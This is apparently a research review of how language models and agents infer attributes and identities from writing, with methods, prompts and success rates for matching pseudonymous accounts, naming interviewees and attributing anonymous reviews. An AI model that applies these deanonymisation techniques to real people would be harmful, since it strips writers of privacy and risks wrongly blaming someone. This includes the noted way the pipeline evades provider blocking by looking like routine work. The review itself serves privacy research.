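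Formal writing can mislead a model about age. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and asked them to match the answers to a male aged 17, a woman aged 28 and a man aged 45. The teenager had written in formal, hedged sentences, while the oldest writer had joked about hockey tickets. DeepSeek V4 attributed the teenager's answer to an adult in 90% of trials, and Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o did so in 81%, compared with the 67% expected from random matching. Claude Fable 5 did so in only 8%.

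Lee chose the texts because they run against the stereotype, so these rates don't measure how often models misjudge age in general. The study did not compare the models with people, who might make the same mistake. Nobody can now produce the signed originals to confirm the recorded ages.

These errors affect people who do not fit the expected pattern, such as a woman asking about cybersecurity or a well-paid speaker of African American English. In re-identification, a wrongly inferred attribute can protect the writer by excluding them from the search. But it also directs the search towards people who have that attribute, and one of them may be blamed for something they did not write.

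### When a model may answer "unknown"

Panda and colleagues counted replies such as "cannot be determined" as abstentions. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 almost never abstained, while GPT-5 nearly always did. Model size did not explain the differences. Caution also varied by attribute. Qwen2.5-72B inferred education for over 95% of the questions but seldom guessed race or gender, possibly because developers train models to be more careful about race and gender than about class and schooling.

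A prompt that encouraged abstention almost eliminated guesses about gender and race. Most of the remaining guesses gave the answer "highly educated." This suggests that models often guess because the request seems to require an answer, and that a simple instruction can prevent much of the guessing. But every question in the test was neutral, so we can't tell from the results whether the same instruction would stop a model from answering when the evidence is good. Abstention raises precision without losing many correct answers only if the model can distinguish text that contains good evidence (the hook turn) from text that doesn't (the cruise).

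Not all newer models abstain more often. In Lee's test, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to match the answers in 15 sessions, sometimes explaining that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous writing sample. GPT-4o, an older model from the same company, never declined, but neither did DeepSeek V4, which is newer than GPT-4o.

### Does stated confidence track accuracy?

Lee asked the models to rate their confidence in each match from 0 to 100. The correlations below can range from −1 to +1, and a positive value means a model tended to be more confident when it was right. The last column comes from a version without the three options. In that version, an estimate of the teenager's age counted as correct if it was within three years or gave a range that included 17.

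| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | Correlation with correctness | Teenager's age correct without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | about 0 | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | about 0 | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence would not help anyone decide which of its answers to trust. On average it matched the model's accuracy, but it was no higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, keeping only the most confident answers would probably have lowered precision. The weakest models were overconfident, while Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, with accuracy far above its stated confidence.

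With only three texts, these correlations may mostly reflect which answer happened to be easy for a model. AutoProfiler's confidence ratings looked much better on Reddit posts, but the two researchers who checked them worked from the same posts as the model and may have shared its stereotypes. Neither test shows that a confidence score is a safe basis for naming someone.

The last column also shows how much a list of options can help. Claude Fable 5 matched the teenager's answer correctly in 92% of trials, but without the options it estimated his age correctly in only 26%. Picking the likeliest writer from three people is much easier than estimating a stranger's age.

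### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A model can give a convincing explanation without being reliable. Lee told the models the correct matches and asked what had led to their original answers. DeepSeek V4 used "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model. In the passages Lee read, it was criticising its own reasoning. It was also the least accurate and most confident model in the main test. Each session started afresh, so it could not learn from these explanations.

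Changing a suspected cue is a better test of whether a model uses it than asking the model to explain its answer. Wang and colleagues asked participants to rewrite comments so that a model could no longer infer an attribute. One comment began "MBA felt right" and mentioned doors opening "career-wise". Deleting "career-wise" did not stop the model from inferring a Master's in business, but replacing "MBA" with "getting my degree" did, so the inference depended on "MBA".

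Several cues can support the same answer, even in a short comment. One text described an executed monarch haunting the "ornate halls" of the Munich Residenz, a former royal palace. The model still inferred Munich when the name was replaced with "a famous palace". It no longer did after a participant called the palace a "local ghost story spot", changed the monarch to a man and removed the word "ornate".

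Khan and colleagues tested cited evidence on a larger scale. Two members of the research team, who did not know which posts GraphProfiler had cited, judged that the cited posts supported its answer in 85% of cases, compared with 33% for random posts from the same user. This shows that the cited posts were relevant, but GraphProfiler may not have relied on them to reach its answer. Deleting the posts is a stricter test, and it gave similar results on SynthPAI and PANDORA. Answers that had all been correct stayed correct in 66.4% of cases after the cited posts were deleted, and in 80.9% after the same number of random posts were deleted. For the character with the tight budget, deleting the cited posts changed the inferred income from low to medium, while deleting random posts left it at low.

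These results suggest that a model's answers depend partly on the evidence it cites. When an answer stays the same after that evidence is removed, other posts may contain the same clue, or the model may be guessing from averages. In one case from Wang and colleagues, a privacy tool changed "my wife" to "a family member" in a comment about travel photographs. The model still guessed that the writer was married, reasoning that people with families are often at an age when marriage is common.

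Researchers can also swap a cue instead of deleting it. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) describes a test of 19 models on 211 short biographies. The paired versions of each biography differ only in the person's name, which is typical of a minority group in one and of white Americans in the other. Any consistent difference in how a model labels the pairs must come from the name. Swapping can therefore reveal the influence of a cue that the model's explanation never mentions.

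Lee kept the three exam answers the same and changed the introduction. Saying that they came from "a community-college biology final" cut Claude Fable 5's accuracy from 94% to 69%, although all three writers had taken the same exam, so the label didn't point to any one of them. A reminder that writers may adapt their style to their audience, as a student does for a teacher, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%. The reminder made no detectable difference to Grok 4.5, GPT-4o or DeepSeek V4.

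## How do models get from a set of attributes to a particular person?

A list of inferred attributes leads to a name only if it matches a named record. A model can search the open web for that record or compare the list with every profile in a fixed candidate pool. Lermen and colleagues tested both approaches in February 2026. In one test, a model with web search correctly named two-thirds of a group of forum users, for a few dollars each. Those users had all linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay hidden.

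### Searching the web for a name

An *agent* is a model that can use tools, such as a search engine, and choose its own next step. To test whether an agent can identify the writer of a set of posts, researchers need writers whose identities they already know. Lermen and colleagues collected 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, whose public biographies linked to their LinkedIn profiles.

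A model summarised each user's posts into a profile of stated and inferred facts. It then removed direct identifiers, meaning anything that would lead straight to the user when typed into a search engine, such as a personal website, a username or the name of their own software project. It kept employers, universities, ages and hobbies. It also kept the names of colleagues and local businesses, because searching for those names would not identify the user directly. The agent then used the edited profile to search the web until it proposed a name or gave up.

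Lermen and colleagues also ran the agent on two small groups of Reddit users, one from academic forums and one of people who had posted their LinkedIn address on a careers forum.

| Group | Users | Right name | Wrong name | No answer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 67% | 90% |
| Reddit, academics | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit, careers forum | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 25% | 90% |

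The published Hacker News counts add up to 337, one short of the total. Each search cost between one and four dollars. Recall was lowest on the careers forum, where many people wrote about software engineering in general terms and left little to search for. The Reddit groups are too small to estimate precision firmly, because nine right answers out of ten are compatible with a true precision from about 60% to 98%.

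Lermen and colleagues could not tell how much of this success came from the model and how much from the search engine. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) recorded every search to find out. They had a model write 822 interviews about using AI at work. Each was based on web pages about a real person who had taken questions on Reddit under their own name. The interviews described employers instead of naming them. Nine models, in 15 configurations, then tried to name the interviewees. The search tool hid results from the Reddit forum where these people had introduced themselves.

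The five best configurations identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the interviewees. When the right name appeared anywhere in the search results, the models identified the person in 91.2% of cases, but even the best configuration retrieved the right name for only 53.3% of the interviews. Finding a page about the person is therefore much harder than recognising that the page fits. When a model retrieved the right name but gave a different answer, it named another specific person in 81.6% of cases.

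The five best configurations were almost equally accurate, although their average search time ranged from 41 to 258 seconds per interview. Some models guessed a name before reading about the person, then used the web to check it. In 22.4% of all interviews, Kimi K3, an open-weight model, put the right name in a query before the name had appeared in any results. In another 19.1%, it searched for the name only after it had appeared in the results.

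### Four stages for matching whole databases

An agent investigates one person at a time, and its searches are hard to repeat exactly. For larger experiments, Lermen and colleagues built a method that compares each person with a fixed pool of candidates. Its four stages are extract, search, reason and calibrate.

In the extract stage, a language model turns posts into a short profile of the writer. In the test on long Reddit histories, the model first discarded comments that revealed nothing about their author. It then listed distinctive traits that were likely to last, such as a profession or a rare hobby.

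The search stage uses *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands of them, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Paediatric nurse in Leeds" and "works on a children's ward in West Yorkshire" have hardly a word in common, but their embeddings would be close. The usual measure of closeness between embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine similarity:

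(*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while that of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is zero. A computer can calculate this quickly enough to rank tens of thousands of profiles and pass on a shortlist.

The reason stage is needed because the right profile is often near the top of the ranking without being first. In the test on Reddit histories, the right profile came first for about 60% of users and was among the first 15 for about 80%. A language model reads the shortlisted profiles and picks the most likely match. In two of the three tests, a stronger model then checked the choice. The model cannot pick a profile that missed the shortlist, so a shortlist of 15 limited recall to about 80% in the Reddit test.

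In the calibrate stage, the method gives each proposed match a confidence score and reports only the matches that meet a chosen threshold. Embedding similarity works poorly as this score. On the Reddit histories, it was barely better than chance at separating users who had a match in the pool from users who had none. Two of the tests therefore used the model's stated confidence instead.

The third method used a tournament in which a model saw two proposed matches at a time and judged which was more plausible. From the results, the method gave each match *i* a rating *r*ᵢ, chosen so that *i* beats *j* with probability *r*ᵢ / (*r*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ), much as chess ratings predict who will win a game. A tournament needs many proposed matches, so it is no use to someone pursuing a single target. When Lermen and colleagues tried it on film forums, a small model's comparisons also ranked the matches less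 well than a stronger model's stated confidence had.

Models' stated confidence was a bad guide to accuracy when Lee asked them to match exam answers to writers, but it worked much better in Wen and Li's test. For the six strongest configurations with search, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of the names that the models rated "high" or "very high". But the labels do not mean the same thing for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when it chose "very high" but only 44% of the time when it chose "high". Someone without a set of known identities to test on would not know which label to trust.

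Each of the four stages resembles ordinary work, such as summarising or ranking, which makes the method hard for a model's provider to block.

### From a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account

In the largest test across two websites, Lermen and colleagues started with known people and looked for their pseudonymous accounts, as a stalker or an employer might. They tried to find the owner of each of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 active Hacker News accounts, which included a match for every profile. As in the agent test, they knew the correct matches from links in the users' own biographies, and they used a model to remove direct identifiers from the Hacker News data.

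For comparison, the researchers adapted Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix method. They recorded which of 332 attributes each person had, such as programming languages, employers and cities. To score two people, they divided the total weight of the attributes both had by the total weight of the attributes either had. Rarer attributes weighed more. An attribute that *c* people had was weighted 1/log(1 + *c*), so a shared employer that nine users had on record would count about four times as much as a shared programming language that 20,000 had.

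| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style baseline | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

A recall of 0.1% is one person out of 987. The baseline ranked the right account first for 5.1% of the profiles, but its scores could not separate those correct matches from the many wrong ones. Embedding search has a milder form of the same problem, since its recall falls sharply between 90% and 99% precision. Giving the checking model more time to reason made no clear difference to recall at 90% precision, but raised it from 36.0% to 45.1% at 99% precision, where fewer mistakes are acceptable.

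The 45.1% recall is less certain than it appears. In their analysis of pool size, Lermen and colleagues report a recall of 33.0% at the same precision, apparently for the same method and the full pool. They do not explain the difference, but very few errors could produce it. At 99% precision, 445 correct answers allow four wrong ones, and 326 correct answers (33.0%) allow three. One or two more or fewer confident mistakes can therefore move the threshold enough to gain or lose over a hundred correct matches. The published confidence interval of 42% to 48% does not include this source of error. At 90% precision, where the threshold depends on dozens of errors, the two analyses agree to within a percentage point.

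### Film forums and accounts split in time

Few people publicly link their accounts, so Lermen and colleagues also made test cases by splitting individual users' Reddit histories in two, then checked whether the method could match the halves.

The first split was by forum. The method had to match what 9,781 people wrote in Reddit's main film forum in 2024 with what they wrote in five smaller ones, using only their film reviews. A model extracted each film's title, an approximate date and a rating, which it usually had to estimate from the comment's tone. Everyone in the test had discussed at least one film in both places.

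| Films discussed in both places | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |
| All | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

An invented example in the paper shows what text adds to a rating. Someone gives a film seven out of ten and praises one actor's fight on a rooftop. Two candidates have equally close ratings, but one writes only about great visuals, while the other mentions the same actor and rooftop. The model picks the second candidate, whereas a method using only the ratings could not tell the two apart.

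These results are still far below those of the original Netflix study, where the known ratings came from the same records that Narayanan and Shmatikov were trying to find. On Reddit, people wrote about different films in each place, and a model had to guess their ratings.

The form of the data also explains much of the baseline's failure. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix experiment with pools of 1,000 subscribers. They altered half of the known ratings by a star and shifted the dates by up to three weeks. With eight known ratings, the old method identified at least 98.3% of the subscribers and GPT-5 identified 99.0%. With two, GPT-5 identified 79.2%, compared with 56% to 60% for the old method, and Claude 4.5 did no better than the old method. A language model therefore adds almost nothing on tables with plenty of entries. Its large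 advantage in the tests by Lermen and colleagues comes from text that the old method could not process properly.

For the second split, Lermen and colleagues divided the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later half. They discarded a year of comments in between so that the halves could not be matched through shared news events. Each half had at least 100 comments. They also added the later halves of 5,000 other users, bringing the pool to 10,000. The baseline compared the forums in which people had posted.

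| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style baseline | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Embedding search | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| Search and reasoning | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| Search, reasoning and tournament | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The paper's abstract reports "up to 68% recall at 90% precision" without identifying the test, and the figure is often repeated the same way. Two results come close. The time-split test reached 67.3%, and the LinkedIn test reached 68.3%, but only with the pool cut to 1,000 accounts. Only the LinkedIn result rounds to 68%. However, the abstract that Lermen and colleagues submitted to the ICLR machine-learning conference includes neither the 68% figure nor the time-split test, which suggests that they added both at the same time and that the figure may come from that test. In either case, the figure does not describe a search for a named person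 among all the accounts on a large website. With the full pool of 89,000 accounts, recall in the LinkedIn test was about 55%.

### What makes a person hard to find

The film results show how much the amount of writing matters, although people who discussed ten films in both places had probably written more revealing reviews as well. The difficulty also depends on how many candidates there are and whether the person is among them.

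Lermen and colleagues measured the effect of pool size by repeating the LinkedIn test with smaller, randomly drawn pools that always included the right account. The last three rows of the table are projections.

| Candidates | Search and reasoning | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
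| 1 million (projected) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 10 million (projected) | 36.2% | 0% |
| 100 million (projected) | 27.4% | 0% |

All the figures are recall at 90% precision. The projections for search and reasoning follow a straight line fitted to the measured results:

recall = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Each tenfold increase in the pool therefore lowers recall by about nine percentage points. The line fits the measured range well but may not hold beyond it, and 100 million candidates is more than 1,100 times the largest pool tested. For the time-split accounts, a similar line through three pool sizes predicts about 35% recall among a million candidates. Lermen and colleagues call that estimate coarse and advise reading it with large margins of error.

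An investigator could first shrink a large pool by inferring the writer's city or profession and removing everyone who doesn't match. The line would overstate the benefit because it describes pools reduced at random, and a thousand nurses from one city are harder to tell apart than a thousand people chosen at random.

The results so far come from tests in which everyone had a match. In practice, most people with a LinkedIn profile have probably never posted on Hacker News, and any account the method returns for them is wrong. Let π be the share of people searched for who have a match in the pool. Precision depends on π and three rates: recall, the false match rate (the share of people with a match who get a wrong answer), and the false positive rate (the share of people without a match who get any answer).

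precision = π × recall / (π × recall + π × false match rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that recall is 50%, the false match rate is 2% and the false positive rate is 1%.

| Share who have a match | Precision |
|---|---|
| 100% | 96% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

The method is the same in every row. When matches are rare, even a small false positive rate applies to so many people that wrong answers outnumber right ones. To restore precision, the investigator has to raise the threshold and accept lower recall.

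Lermen and colleagues tested this on the Reddit accounts split in time, using 5,000 people with a match and 5,000 without one. They measured the three rates at each threshold and used the formula to calculate precision for different values of π. They left out the tournament because its ratings depend on which other people are in the test. They report that recall at 90% precision never fell below about 9%, even when they assumed that only one person in 10,000 had a match.

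The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. If one person in 10,000 has a match, 90% precision at 9% recall requires a false positive rate of about one in a million. With only 5,000 unmatched people, the lowest nonzero rate the test could measure was one in 5,000, and a single false positive would have limited precision to 33% even with perfect recall. The 9% must therefore come from a threshold at which the method gave no answer for any of the 5,000. The formula then treats the false positive rate as exactly zero, so precision no longer depends on π and recall levels off. But with no false positives among 5,000 people, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.06%, which would put precision below 2%. The test does show that the method can recognise some matches with great confidence when a fair share of people have one, but not how well it works when almost nobody does.

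### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals about their use of AI. The interviewer also asked the 125 scientists among them to describe a recent research project. Anthropic had redacted some of the details.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a model to pick out the 24 scientists who had mentioned a specific published work in their interviews. An agent then searched the web for publications that fit the work described and rated each candidate. It matched seven interviews with "very high" confidence. Li checked these matches by hand against the publications and accepted six. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

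Finding the publication does not always identify the interviewee. A paper with five authors leaves five candidates, unless the interview reveals the person's role in the project. Some of Li's six matches were theses, which have a single author.

Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on interviews with 33 scientists who had talked about past research. It proposed 11 names. The researchers rejected two because the interview contradicted the person's academic record, and they judged the other nine correct. Ko and colleagues separately identified six scientists but could not tell whether they were the same six Li had identified. In one case, their agent matched an interviewee's description of a research philosophy to nearly the same words in a public profile.

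Wen and Li extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. Because a web search can turn up a different person each time, they ran the agent up to four times on each interview that it had linked to a named individual. They accepted a name only if it came up at least three times, including at least twice with high confidence. Of the 72 interviews that reached this check, 42 passed. A separate method, in which identification was never stated as the goal, added one more, for a total of 43, or 3.4% of the interviews.

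No one has confirmed any of these matches with the interviewees. The hand checks compared many details, including methods, timelines and team composition, so most of the matches are probably right. But colleagues in the same laboratory share many of those details, and a model can return the same wrong person four times. The 3.4% could also be too low, because Wen and Li used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, and a strict rule. Li points out that more interviews will become identifiable as scientists publish work that was still under review when they described it.

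In the interviews, some scientists admitted doubts about their technical skills and others criticised their collaborators, which they may not want a colleague or employer to read. Li reported the problem to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested withdrawing the data. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and had been told to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by January 2026. In the interviews with the general workforce, however, the interviewer had promised that nothing people shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

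### Do the results carry over to people who hide?

The users in the Hacker News tests had linked their accounts to their real names. People who do that have little reason to be careful in their posts and are likely to have a public career that a search engine can find. Their writing still differs from that of someone who wants to stay hidden, even after the link and username are removed. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts and that their recall may be too high.

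They argue, however, that the false positive rate does carry over outside the test. The method should return no name more often for people who reveal little, but they see no reason why it should return a wrong name more often. On this view, the method finds fewer people, but a name it returns is still likely to be right.

The second part of that conclusion does not follow, because if the rate of wrong answers stays constant, precision falls as recall falls. At 99% precision, the LinkedIn test gives about 451 right answers and 4.6 wrong ones per 1,000 people. If careful people are ten times harder to find and the number of wrong answers stays the same, there are 45 right answers per 1,000 people and precision falls to 91%. If they are a hundred times harder to find, precision falls to about 50%.

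Averaged over all of Wen and Li's configurations, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. Of the confident answers, 90% were right for professors and 48% for actors. These figures imply about 5.7 wrong names per 100 attempts on professors and 6.5 per 100 on actors. The rate of wrong answers was therefore similar for two very different groups, as Lermen and colleagues predicted, but confident answers about actors were much less reliable. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's institution, field and publications together identify one person in public indexes, whereas the cast of a film shares the same credit.

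Models might give wrong answers more often for people who deliberately give a false city or job, because the false details may fit somebody else. None of these tests included writers who were trying to mislead.

Wen and Li's interviewees had also identified themselves in public, and the facts in each interview came from web pages about them, so the 48% is no better an estimate for ordinary people. Ko and colleagues tried data from people who had not volunteered their names. From search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006, they chose 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs or unusual interests. For ten of these, an agent proposed identities that the researchers could corroborate by hand. They also selected 30 conversations with privacy-relevant content from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions and masked names and addresses. The agent identified one person from these conversations.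 The logs came from a group of at most 12 possible users whom the researchers knew, so they could confirm that the name belonged to a member.

Those successes came from the most revealing material in each collection. Together with the 3.4% from the Anthropic interviews, they suggest that current methods can identify only a small share of people from a typical conversation or interview. A pseudonymous account with hundreds of posts contains far more clues, but researchers have measured success rates for such accounts only on people who had revealed who they were or on histories that the researchers had split.

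## Can a model name a writer without searching for anything?

Some models can, if the writer has published a lot. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web search, list of candidates or writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 unpublished conference reviews. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Models almost never gave the right name for a writer they had no knowledge of.

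The search-based methods of Lermen and colleagues need a web page or a candidate profile to match. In these tests, the model could use only what it retained from its training data.

### Older methods needed a list of suspects

*Stylometry* is the measurement of writing style, usually to work out who wrote a text. In a 1964 study, Mosteller and Wallace used the rates of ordinary words such as "upon" to decide whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote the disputed *Federalist* essays. These words are useful because a writer tends to use them at a steady rate whatever the subject.

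In 2002 John Burrows proposed a simple measure called Delta. It takes the most common words in a collection of texts and converts each word's frequency into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations above or below the collection's average. The distance between a disputed text and a candidate is the average gap between their z-scores over *n* words:

Delta = (|*z*₁(text) − *z*₁(candidate)| + … + |*z*ₙ(text) − *z*ₙ(candidate)|) / *n*

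Suppose we compare only two words, and the disputed text has z-scores of 1.0 and −0.5 for them. A candidate with scores of 0.8 and −0.3 has a Delta of 0.2, while a candidate with −0.9 and 0.7 has a Delta of 1.55, so the first candidate is more likely to be the author. The calculation needs a sample of each candidate's writing, and it ranks someone first even if the true author is not on the list.

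Some methods that use language models still need a list of candidate authors. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that either starts with named target authors or first searches for possible authors of a news article and then compares them. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) ran two open-weight models offline, so any name had to come from the models themselves. It left out the larger commercial models because they might draw on outside data without the researchers' knowledge. This is less of a concern for the conference reviews in Desai and colleagues' study, because nobody had published who wrote them and a model could not have looked up the answer even with a hidden search.

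### The texts and the scoring

The 15,136 conference reviews came from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where 3,342 people assessed submissions anonymously. Hal Daumé III, who co-wrote the paper, had co-chaired the programme and ran these tests himself, so his co-authors never saw the reviews. Six researchers, including four of the paper's authors, contributed another 398 of their own unpublished reviews.

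The rest of the material was public: signed journal reviews, papers on language technology, short stories and Reddit comments. All of it was posted after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, so it cannot have been in that model's training data. Fable 5.2 came out about ten days after the collection ended, but its training data officially stops in June.

Desai and colleagues removed bylines and similar giveaways from the texts. Their full prompt told the model to name the author even if it was unsure, and to give a list of clues, the deciding factor and a confidence level. Results were only modestly worse when they just asked "Who wrote this text?" With that question, Fable 5.2 got 128 of 500 journal reviews right, compared with 134 using the full prompt, and 157 of 500 Reddit comments, compared with 181.

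An answer normally had to match the full name or username exactly, apart from details such as accents and titles. For papers, naming any one author was enough. The ICML test also accepted abbreviated first names and missing or extra middle names. Under exact matching, Fable 5.2's score on ICML reviews falls from 55.4% to 50.1%.

| Text | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
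|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.4% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Six contributors' reviews | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Signed journal reviews | 789 | 39.3% | 28.4% | 30.7% | 24.1% | 9.9% |
| Papers | 90 | 57.3% | 43.2% | 40.0% | 28.9% | 10.1% |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

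The rows for journal reviews and papers leave out texts that a detector classified as machine-written. With those texts included, Fable 5.2 named 21% of the journal reviewers and an author of 46% of the papers. On the 90 reviews from *Nature* and its sister journals, it scored 78%.

The ICML result is the strongest in the table because it covers thousands of reviewers and the answers were never public. The model also had to recognise people across genres, since researchers publish far more papers than signed reviews. However, outsiders cannot repeat the test without the confidential reviews. The 398 contributed reviews are weaker evidence because a few people dominate them. Opus 5.5 named the two most senior contributors on 66% of their 174 ordinary reviews, but the other four people on only 23% of their 92. The remaining texts were meta-reviews, which summarise other reviewers' opinions,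 and every model did worse on them.

### What the 69% on Reddit covers

The 69% figure comes from 165 comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the year to May 2026.

| Posts and comments in the forum that year | Test comments | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2.1% | 0% |
| 1 to 50 | 569 | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| 51 to 200 | 254 | 33.1% | 18.4% |
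| 201 to 500 | 223 | 53.6% | 29.0% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 68.9% | 36.0% |

The 31% average gives extra weight to prolific users, who supplied several comments each. Fable 5.2 identified 26% of the 860 users at least once. Every comment had at least 200 words, which is long for Reddit, and most of the 32 forums deal with science, engineering or programming. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 79% of comments in a C++ programming forum, but 13% in a forum for questions about anthropology.

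Fable 5.2 identified about 225 people, far more than it could have by always guessing the best-known regular in each forum. That strategy would identify at most 32 people, one per forum.

The practical threat is harder to judge, because Desai and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on someone's Reddit comments can recognise their writing elsewhere. Every Reddit comment already shows a username, so recognising the writer matters when the same person posts from a second account or sends an unsigned complaint to an employer.

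### Why familiar writers are easier to name

Desai and colleagues propose that accuracy depends on how much text by or about a writer was in a model's training data. They could not inspect that data for commercial models, so they gave each model only a name or username and prompted it to rate how familiar the name was, from 0 to 3. They did this twice and averaged the ratings.

Fable 5.2 correctly named none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0, but it was right on 76% of reviews by those it rated 3. The table splits Opus 5.5's results on the public texts in the same way, at an average rating of 1.5.

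| Text | Correct when rating is below 1.5 | Correct when rating is 1.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 1 of 135 (1%) | 40 of 71 (56%) |
| Reddit comments | 35 of 840 (4%) | 173 of 397 (44%) |
| Reviews in *Nature*-family journals | 6 of 16 (38%) | 42 of 68 (62%) |
| Reviews in other journals | 22 of 890 (2%) | 161 of 547 (29%) |

On Reddit, familiarity ratings were a better predictor than posting activity of which accounts Opus 5.5 identified. When an identified account was paired at random with an unidentified one, the identified account had the higher rating about 89% of the time and the higher posting activity 78% of the time, counting ties as half. One model's ratings also predicted another model's success. Opus 5.5 named 35% of the journal reviewers whom Gemini 4 Argon rated as familiar and 4.5% of the others.

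Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a model is unlikely to produce an arbitrary username it has never encountered. Results for unknown writers would therefore be near zero even if recognising style played no role. Models may also simply guess prominent people more often, which would make those people's texts look easier to identify.

An imitation test gives more direct evidence that a model stores something about individual writers. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum, had it write two comments in that user's style, and then asked it who had written each one. Among accounts it rated as familiar, Opus 5.5 named the imitated user at least once for 45% of the 166 it had identified from real comments, and for 4% of the 219 it had failed to identify. Recognizing a username is therefore not enough. The model also needs to know something about how the person writes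 or what they write about, and the test does not show which.

Evidence for the training-data explanation is weaker. For ICML reviewers, the outside measure that correlated best with Fable 5.2's accuracy was how often a reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in a large open collection of training text. The correlation was only 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a reviewer's number of papers and 0.11 for citations. The open collection is only a stand-in for Anthropic's data, so a weak correlation is not surprising. A decisive test would compare two copies of a model, one trained with a given writer's texts and one without them.

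### More reasoning helps with half-known writers

Commercial models have settings for how much reasoning they do before answering. Desai and colleagues varied this setting on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts.

| Fable 5.2's familiarity with the account | Low effort | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 0% | 7.7% |
| A little familiar | 8.0% | 18.0% | 38.2% |
| Moderately familiar | 69.7% | 71.1% | 84.9% |
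| Very familiar | 88.1% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

The researchers compare this to recalling facts, where reasoning helps models more with rare facts than with common ones. Likewise, a model can name a well-known user immediately but needs to reason to identify one it only half knows. The jump from 8% to 38% rests on only 19 accounts, so its size is very uncertain. The paper's text gives 44% instead of 38%, apparently because that figure includes only comments that the model answered at both settings. Opus 5.5 shows a similar jump, from 11% to 34%, but it also gained 12 points on accounts it knew very well, so the lack of improvement in the bottom row may be particular to Fable 5.2.

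In the main tests, Fable 5.2 ran at high effort, so its 31% on Reddit is probably below what it can do. Opus 5.5 ran at medium effort, but that explains little of the gap between the two models. Moving Opus 5.5 from medium to high raised its score by only half a point on accounts about which it had at least a little information.

### A low stated confidence can still be reliable

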